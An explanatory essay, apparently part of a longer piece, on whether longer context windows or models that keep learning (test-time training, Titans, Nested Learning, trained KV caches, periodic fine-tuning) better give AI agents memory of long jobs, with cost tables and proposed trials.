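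Short or simple inputs give little need for anything more elaborate than the context window. GPT-5 finds a single fact with nearly 100% accuracy with or without recursion, and recursion has a consistent advantage only above about 16,000 tokens. Reading everything was also cheaper on OOLONG, at $0.14 per task compared with $0.43 for one level of recursive calls. But on BrowseComp-Plus the recursive design averaged $0.99, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5 mini read the whole collection would cost $1.50 to $2.75.

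These tests used models from 2025, and both sides have improved since. They also start with a finished body of text, whereas a working agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, so they are better evidence about searching an archive than about remembering a long job.

### The case for unmet demand

Epoch AI argues that a million tokens is far too few for a model to learn a job by watching it. It assumes 250 tokens per screen image and two images a second, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens covers about half an hour of recording, and 10 million covers just under six hours. Ten billion covers 5,556 hours, about eight months of recording day and night or nearly three years of ordinary working hours.

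The estimate for text is much lower. Epoch supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, which adds 60,000. It rounds the total up to 100,000 a day, or about 35 million a year. No recording would capture the silent thought, and without it, a year of reading takes about 11 million tokens.

The table shows how much these choices matter. The figures are based on a working year of 2,000 hours, with Epoch's 100,000 tokens of text spread over an eight-hour day. The second row is an illustrative case with sharper images, and the last row describes an agent that writes 50 tokens a second and whose output makes up a fifth of its history.

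| Record of work | Tokens per hour | 1 million holds | 10 million holds | Tokens per working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 250-token images a second (Epoch) | 1.8 million | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 3.6 billion |
| Two 1,500-token images a second | 10.8 million | 6 minutes | 56 minutes | 21.6 billion |
| One 250-token image every 10 seconds | 90,000 | 11 hours | 111 hours | 180 million |
| Text read and thought (Epoch) | 12,500 | 80 hours | 800 hours | 25 million |
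| Full history of a busy agent | 900,000 | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 1.8 billion |

The yearly totals differ by a factor of nearly 900. Two images a second is probably far more than most office work requires, since a screen often stays the same while someone reads or types. Software could save an image only when the screen changes. But 250 tokens may be too few to make out a dense spreadsheet, and Epoch says screens full of text may need more.

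A request can reach other limits before it fills the window. In March 2026 Anthropic raised its limit to 600 images per request. At two images a second, that covers five minutes of recording, and at 250 tokens each, the images take up only 150,000 tokens. A customer would need a higher image limit, rather than a longer window, to show Epoch's half-hour recording to Claude.

All five records outgrow a million tokens within two working weeks. Demand for longer windows would be large if models needed the complete records, but they probably don't need most of the contents. Many screen images are nearly identical, and much of an agent's history consists of search results that it won't use again. One of Anthropic's customers says Claude Code can use over 100,000 tokens just searching databases and source code, as much as Epoch allows for a person's whole day of reading and thinking.

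The need is more convincing where many distant details matter together and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Examples include rewriting a large, tangled program, whose code may not fit into a million tokens, and working on a legal dispute with thousands of letters. Such work may be valuable enough to support a specialist product, even if it is too rare to change the default window size for everyone. Demand would be much broader if models could learn a job from a long record in the window, which is a different ability from looking things up in it.

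### Measuring demand above a million

Developers could make usage data more informative by publishing the distribution of session lengths, including how often agents reach the limit and how often users then have to re-enter lost information. OpenAI could already report how many Codex subscribers turn on the full window and how much of it they fill. If hardly any went beyond 500,000 tokens, a 5-million-token window would have few immediate customers, at least among programmers.

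But people might fill a longer window just because it is there. A developer could run a better test by randomly assigning similar agent jobs to limits of 272,000, 1 million and 5 million tokens, using one model that is accurate at all three lengths and letting every agent search files and keep notes. If the success rate at a million tokens were 70%, about 3,600 jobs in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 73% at 5 million. The developer would also need to record the cost of each finished job, because a small gain might not justify a much larger bill.

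Subquadratic's Savant, which has a 4-million-token window, offers an early chance to see whether users go beyond a million tokens, though customers may avoid it for reasons unrelated to length. A flagship model that accepted several million tokens, read them reliably and added no surcharge would provide decisive evidence. If a substantial share of its agent sessions still passed a million tokens after six months, and those sessions succeeded more often than compacted ones, demand would be a good reason to expect further growth. If users kept compacting at 300,000 or 400,000 tokens, laboratories would have little commercial reason to extend the window further.

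## Will models that keep learning replace longer windows?

Models that keep learning probably won't replace the context window, but they may remove the main reason to build windows of hundreds of millions of tokens. In experiments so far, a model that updates its weights as it reads can retain the gist of a long text but loses most exact details. Several of the best results come from models that combine this kind of learning with ordinary attention.

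### Two meanings of continual learning

Epoch AI uses "continual learning" broadly to mean the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after release, and notes that some definitions require training on new data that changes the weights. If an assistant follows a correction from last month because the correction is still in its window, that counts as continual learning under the broad definition but not under the narrower ones, since the assistant's weights haven't changed.

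Part of the dispute about long windows comes from this ambiguity. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that a new programmer may need six months to understand a code base, whereas a model does it by reading the code into its window. He treated continual learning as a further capability that Anthropic was still working on, but the one approach he described was to make the context longer, which the narrow definition would not count as continual learning however well it worked.

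Researchers also disagree about who the learning is for. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chatbot that a company could retrain every hour on the latest news, giving every user the same updated model, with an assistant that adapts to one user, as a person learns from their own life. Only the second kind of learning competes directly with a long window, because a window also holds one user's material.

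### Learning inside the window

A model can pick up a task from examples in its window without any change to its weights. If it sees twenty transcripts that an editor has corrected, it can imitate the corrections in the next one. Epoch points out that reasoning models sometimes correct their own mistakes partway through a problem, and suggests that a model could use those corrections in later work if they stayed in its window. Epoch cites Aman Sanger, a co-founder of the company behind the coding tool Cursor, who has alluded to the idea, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has sketched how it might work.

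Epoch suggests using a model's idle time, or "sleep-time compute", to go over recent work and connect it with what is already in the model's context, so the window wouldn't have to hold a raw record. Reinforcement learning could then reward the versions of that context that lead to better work. Epoch also suggests storing experience in a trained KV cache, which could preserve more than a text summary. That would be hard to classify under the narrow definition, because training would produce the memory without changing the model's weights.

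Epoch mentions two obstacles that a longer window wouldn't remove. Much of what people do at work never reaches a computer in a form a model can read. Models also tend to keep returning to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users often start a new one. That is a serious problem for learning through the context window, because past mistakes are among the most useful things to learn from.

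Amodei was more optimistic. He said learning in context is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term", and that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He thought this, together with ordinary training, might be enough for most of what he expects AI to do. He also said nothing prevents longer contexts from working, because training and serving them are "engineering problems". Patel objected that windows had stayed in roughly the same range for two years and that users see models get worse on long inputs. Amodei replied that models can get worse when a company trains them at one length and serves them at a longer one.

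Anthropic made a million-token window generally available the following month and hasn't offered a longer one since. That is a reason to doubt that longer windows are an easy way to achieve continual learning, though it doesn't refute Amodei, because an engineering problem can still be expensive or a low priority.

### The case for changing the model

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that today's models don't improve with practice as people do. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving the next student notes on what went wrong. He thinks no notes would be good enough, and that text summaries have the same weakness. He reports that Claude Code often undid a hard-won improvement after compaction because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

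This is a good argument against summaries, but a weaker one against long windows. A window that held every attempt and every correction would contain much more than the notes. Patel himself gives an example of this working. When he writes an essay with a model, its first few suggestions are bad, but they become good after he has rewritten several paragraphs. He loses that benefit when the session ends, but a longer window could keep that session and many others.

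Patel's argument is stronger for skills that nobody writes down. Amodei told him that few users of Claude Code complain about its lack of experience at their company. Patel answered that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the code base records most of what a newcomer needs. There is no such record of a video editor's sense of what an audience likes. In Patel's experience, models did a seven-out-of-ten job choosing clips from a transcript, and he had no way to help them improve over time.

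The two also differ on timing, though less than one might expect. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Eight months later, Amodei guessed that within one to three years a model could match a human editor with six months' experience, and called this "more like a 50/50 thing".

Storage and computation are another reason to change the model instead of keeping everything. An assistant that keeps its user's whole history has ten times as much to store after ten years as after one, and with full attention it must also process ten times as many earlier tokens for each new one. The model's weights stay the same size however much text it processes.

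### Updating weights while reading

In test-time training, a model continues to train on the text that a user gives it. Tandon and colleagues start with a model whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. It reads about 1,000 tokens at a time and tries to predict each one from those before it. It then adjusts some of its weights to reduce its errors:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient

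The gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the weights would increase the error, so the model changes the weights in the opposite direction. η sets the size of the step. The model then reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights, and it makes the same kind of update after every 1,000 tokens it writes.

The updates change only a quarter of the model's blocks. Within those blocks, they change only a layer that processes each token separately, not the attention layer. Each updated block also has a second layer that processes tokens separately and never changes, to protect what the model learned in its original training. When the team updated only 3 of the 24 blocks in a smaller model, that model fell behind full attention on longer texts, probably because it had too little room to store them.

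Ordinary training produces weights that predict well without further updates, but a few quick updates won't necessarily improve them. The "end-to-end" version therefore includes these updates in training. The model makes all its updates on each training text in order, and the training process then changes the starting weights to reduce the errors the model made along the way. In a small experiment without attention, updates barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but worked almost as well as full attention when the weights had been trained this way.

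The team then trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The end-to-end version predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length. It also processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast, because the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. But when the team hid a short string in a text of 128,000 tokens, the model almost never found it.

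| Hidden string | Full attention | 8,000-token attention only | Same, with weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 99% | 7% | 6% |
| Number | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| Long random code | 64% | 5% | 3% |

The last 8,000 tokens make up 6.25% of the text, so a model that finds only strings its attention still covers would score about 6%. The pattern is the same at shorter lengths, with a passkey score of 46% at 16,000 tokens, where attention covers half the text, and 24% at 32,000, where it covers a quarter. The weight updates seem to have added nothing to exact recall.

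The better predictions are also weaker evidence of memory than they seem. Most of the advantage over full attention comes from tokens near the start of the text, including the first 1,000, which the model reads before it makes any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the model's starting weights can specialise in the current passage because later updates will prepare it for later passages. The updates do matter, however, since without them the model with limited attention fell further behind full attention as texts grew longer.

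Rehearsing the updates also makes training 3.4 times slower than usual at 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers do most training. The team suggests starting from an ordinary trained model to avoid much of the extra training time. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) looks for a way to use prediction errors in existing models with less computation, because calculating full gradients through every adapted layer would require a lot of it.

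Recall may improve too. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy at finding a passkey in texts eight times as long as those used in training. But a passkey is the easiest of these strings to find, and the largest model in that study had only 1.3 billion parameters.

### Learned memory modules

Another approach gives the model a separate memory that changes as it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a design from Google Research in which the memory is itself a small neural network. For each token, the model produces a key and a value, and the memory tries to predict the value from the key. If the prediction is badly wrong, the token was surprising and the memory changes a lot. If it is nearly right, the memory hardly changes. In symbols,

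S_t = ηS_{t−1} − θg_t

M_t = (1 − α)M_{t−1} + S_t

Here M is the memory, g is the gradient of its prediction error and S is the accumulated surprise. θ sets how strongly the memory reacts to the current token. η carries some of the surprise over to the following tokens, which often explain a surprising event. α makes old content fade to make room for new content. The model adjusts θ, η and α as it reads. For example, it can drop the earlier surprise when the subject changes.

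Titans' memory module alone scored 80.6% on the hardest of three retrieval tests with 16,000 tokens of text, and a version that also used attention scored 95.2%. Three competing designs with fixed-size memories scored zero. Titans also did better than GPT-4 at connecting facts scattered through very long documents, although its developers had trained it for that task. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the design would perform in a flagship model.

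Outside researchers have had less success. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, found no official code about nine months after the original paper and had to guess at several parts of the design. In their version the memory usually helped, but the complete model didn't always beat ordinary ones. When they froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory, accuracy on news text changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly declined with further training. They suspect that the rest of the model has to learn to use what the memory stores. However, their texts had at most 512 tokens, so they tested the mechanism only over short spans.

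*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several layers of memory that change at different speeds. Fast layers adapt to the current text but soon forget it, while slow layers retain information longer. When a fast layer forgets something, the model may recover part of it from a slower one. Their model, Hope, combines these layers with a version of Titans that also learns how to update itself. The table gives scores in percent at 16,000 tokens, including those for a version of Hope that uses full attention in place of the Titans part.

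| Task | Ordinary transformer | Hope | Hope with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Find a number | 94.2 | 78.2 | 94.4 |
| Find a long random code | 40.8 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Find the line for one of several keys | 61.4 | 14.8 | 60.8 |
| Answer several queries | 29.8 | 14.2 | 30.6 |
| Find several values for one key | 21.5 | 11.4 | 24.8 |

Hope does worse than the ordinary transformer on every task except passkey retrieval. Adding full attention to Hope closes the gap, but the combined model is only slightly better than the transformer on most tasks and slightly worse on one, so attention accounts for nearly all of its performance, at least on retrieval.

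The learning results are more encouraging. Behrouz and colleagues converted two Llama 3 models so that some of their layers could change at different speeds, then taught them to sort short texts into dozens of categories, introduced a few at a time. On all three datasets, the converted models beat versions that relied only on examples in the window. The converted models kept Llama's attention, so the results support adding slower memory to a window but don't show that a model could do without the window.

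### Trained caches

A cartridge is a small KV cache that a developer trains in advance to stand in for a long document. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) initialize the cartridge with the ordinary cache for the document's opening. They then give the model pieces of the document, each 512 to 4,096 tokens long, and the model generates questions and answers about each piece. Training adjusts the cartridge until the model, using only that cache, gives nearly the same probabilities for each next word as it did with the piece in its context. The model's weights stay frozen.

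The made-up conversations were essential. When the team trained the cache only to predict the document's text, the model could recite the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it answered other kinds of questions badly. With the conversations, cartridges matched the quality of having the whole document in the window while using 38.6 times less memory on average. A server could also produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second.

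Cartridges can also let a model use a text longer than its window. The team made a cartridge for a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, and gave it to a Llama model with a 128,000-token window. The model translated Kalamang into English much better than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its window, and about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version that people had edited down to the useful parts.

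This approach suits a textbook or a company's annual report, which many people will ask about. It suits a working agent much less, because the agent's history changes every few seconds and training a good cartridge took about half an hour on eight H100 chips, even for a model with only 8 billion parameters. The agent could train a new cartridge overnight and keep the current day's work in its ordinary window, but that window would still need to be long enough for a day's work.

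A cartridge may also save money without making the model much better at learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods on sequences of tasks, including new subjects and facts that change over time. Cartridges and a form of test-time training made models more efficient but didn't substantially improve their ability to learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, although unreliable feedback could disrupt it.

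### Fine-tuning from time to time

The most familiar method is to train the model periodically on new material. Its classic weakness is forgetting, because new training can overwrite old knowledge. Eyuboglu and colleagues saw this when they stored documents in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights. As the adapters grew from 0.15 GB to 1.06 GB, the model's score on a general knowledge test unrelated to the documents fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar sizes, the score fell only to 54.3%.

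*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching Qwen3 models twenty facts one after another. The models could easily recite a new fact but had more trouble using it. Training on varied examples helped more than repeating the same statement, which fits the finding that cartridges need made-up conversations. If an assistant has to invent and train on dozens of examples for every correction, learning in the weights will be much slower than adding one sentence to the window.

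*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares weight updates with examples in the prompt. On some simple tasks, an updated model with no examples did as well as the original model with about eight. In another test, an update raised accuracy from 40.8% to 59.1%, while sixteen worked solutions in the prompt raised it to 67.4%. The update thus achieved 69% of the gain from the worked solutions without using any of the context window. But a short trigger phrase in the prompt did about as well as the update, raising accuracy to 59.0%.

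### What a personal memory costs to serve

When customers share one copy of a model's weights, the chip can read the weights from memory once and apply them to everyone's next token together. This is a large part of why the service is cheap. If every customer has different weights, the chip has to load and apply each set separately. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that serving separate LoRA adapters to many users takes special software, whereas a server can load a cartridge the way it loads any stored cache.

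The size of the personal part matters too. In a 760-million-parameter model, the end-to-end method updates 88 million parameters, or about 12%. As an illustration, the same share of a 100-billion-parameter model would be 11.6 billion parameters, or 23 GB at 2 bytes each. The table compares those 23 GB with the cache needed for a year of reading and thinking, which Epoch estimates at 35 million tokens. It shows the cache at two sizes per token, the one DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs and the one Kimi K3 probably needs.

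| Personal memory | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cache at 890 bytes per token | 31 GB | 312 GB |
| Cache at 25 KB per token | 875 GB | 8.8 TB |
| Updated weights | 23 GB | 23 GB |

With the compact cache, a user's history would have to reach 26 million tokens, or about nine months at the rate Epoch estimates, before personal weights took less space than the cache. With the larger cache, the weights would already take less space at about a million tokens. So the smaller caches that make longer windows possible also make it harder for personal weights to save space.

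A fixed size has its own drawback, because the model has to fit more and more into the same space. When Tandon and colleagues tested the 760-million-parameter model on 128,000 tokens, it had nearly 700 updated parameters for each token it read. In the example above, the model would have about 330 per token after one year and 33 after ten. Nobody knows how much it would still remember by then. The loss might be acceptable, since most of what a person reads isn't worth remembering exactly, but the model would have to choose well what to keep.

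### What companies offer in late 2026

Products with "memory" already exist, but those described publicly mostly store text, such as the notes that Codex and Claude Fable 5 keep. According to Latent Space, Hermes Agent, which users can run on their own computers, retains skills and facts about its user.

Storing text in this way is continual learning only in the broad sense. Amodei said in February 2026 that agents didn't learn continuously and ran on a fixed set of weights. There is no public sign that any flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has since begun to change its weights for individual users as it works. In December 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel predicted that labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Whether his first prediction came true depends on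 whether better notes count as continual learning.

Text has practical advantages that research papers rarely measure. A user can read a note, correct it or delete it. A note also keeps working when the provider replaces the model, as Anthropic did when it followed Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about two months. Personal weights and trained caches are specific to one model, so the provider would have to rebuild them for each new release. To do that well, it would need to keep the original record, which removes some of the saving.

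### Replacement or combination

Updating a model's weights could replace a long window only if the model could recall exact details from them, which is what these methods do worst so far. Such details include the wording of a clause for a lawyer or the name of a function for a programmer. An agent could look them up in files, but it would still need a window large enough for whatever it found.

Combining continued learning with a context window seems more promising than replacing the window. In Tandon and colleagues' experiments, test-time training improved predictions at 8,000 tokens even when the model already used full attention. They compare the changing weights to long-term memory and the attention window to short-term memory, and expect that better short-term memory will improve the combination further. *Select-TTT* (2026) similarly treats test-time training as compatible with more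 efficient attention, since test-time training changes what the model retains, while efficient attention reduces the computation needed for long inputs. *Weight-Space Programming* adds that weight updates designed for use with examples work better than either updates or examples alone.

If this continues, learned memory will compete mainly with the longest proposed windows. Epoch hopes to fit work experience into billions of tokens, but a model could compress most of that experience into habits and general knowledge. A window of a few million tokens is for the documents and recent work that the model must get exactly right. Better learning would do little to reduce the need for these windows, and might increase it if companies started to trust agents with longer and more complicated jobs.

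### A trial on one long job

The existing comparisons mostly use small models and short tests, so they can't show which kind of memory would make an assistant better at a job. A more useful trial would give copies of one capable model the same long record of work, such as a video editor's drafts and the comments on them. One copy would have the full record in its window. A second would have a million-token window with notes and search. A third would update its weights but have only a short window. A fourth would have the same setup as the second and also update its weights.

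Each copy would then edit new videos for the same client. The researchers would score the work, ask each copy about exact details in old comments, check whether it had become worse at unrelated tasks, and record the total cost. They could start with about 4 million tokens, the length that Subquadratic's Savant accepts, and use more as longer windows become available.

If the third copy matched the first on both the editing and the details, weights could replace a long window for this kind of work. If only the fourth did, developers would have good reason to stop extending windows at a few million tokens and work on models that keep learning. If the copy with the full record edited clearly better than all the others, and its lead grew with the length of the record, Epoch would be right that a much longer window is worth building.
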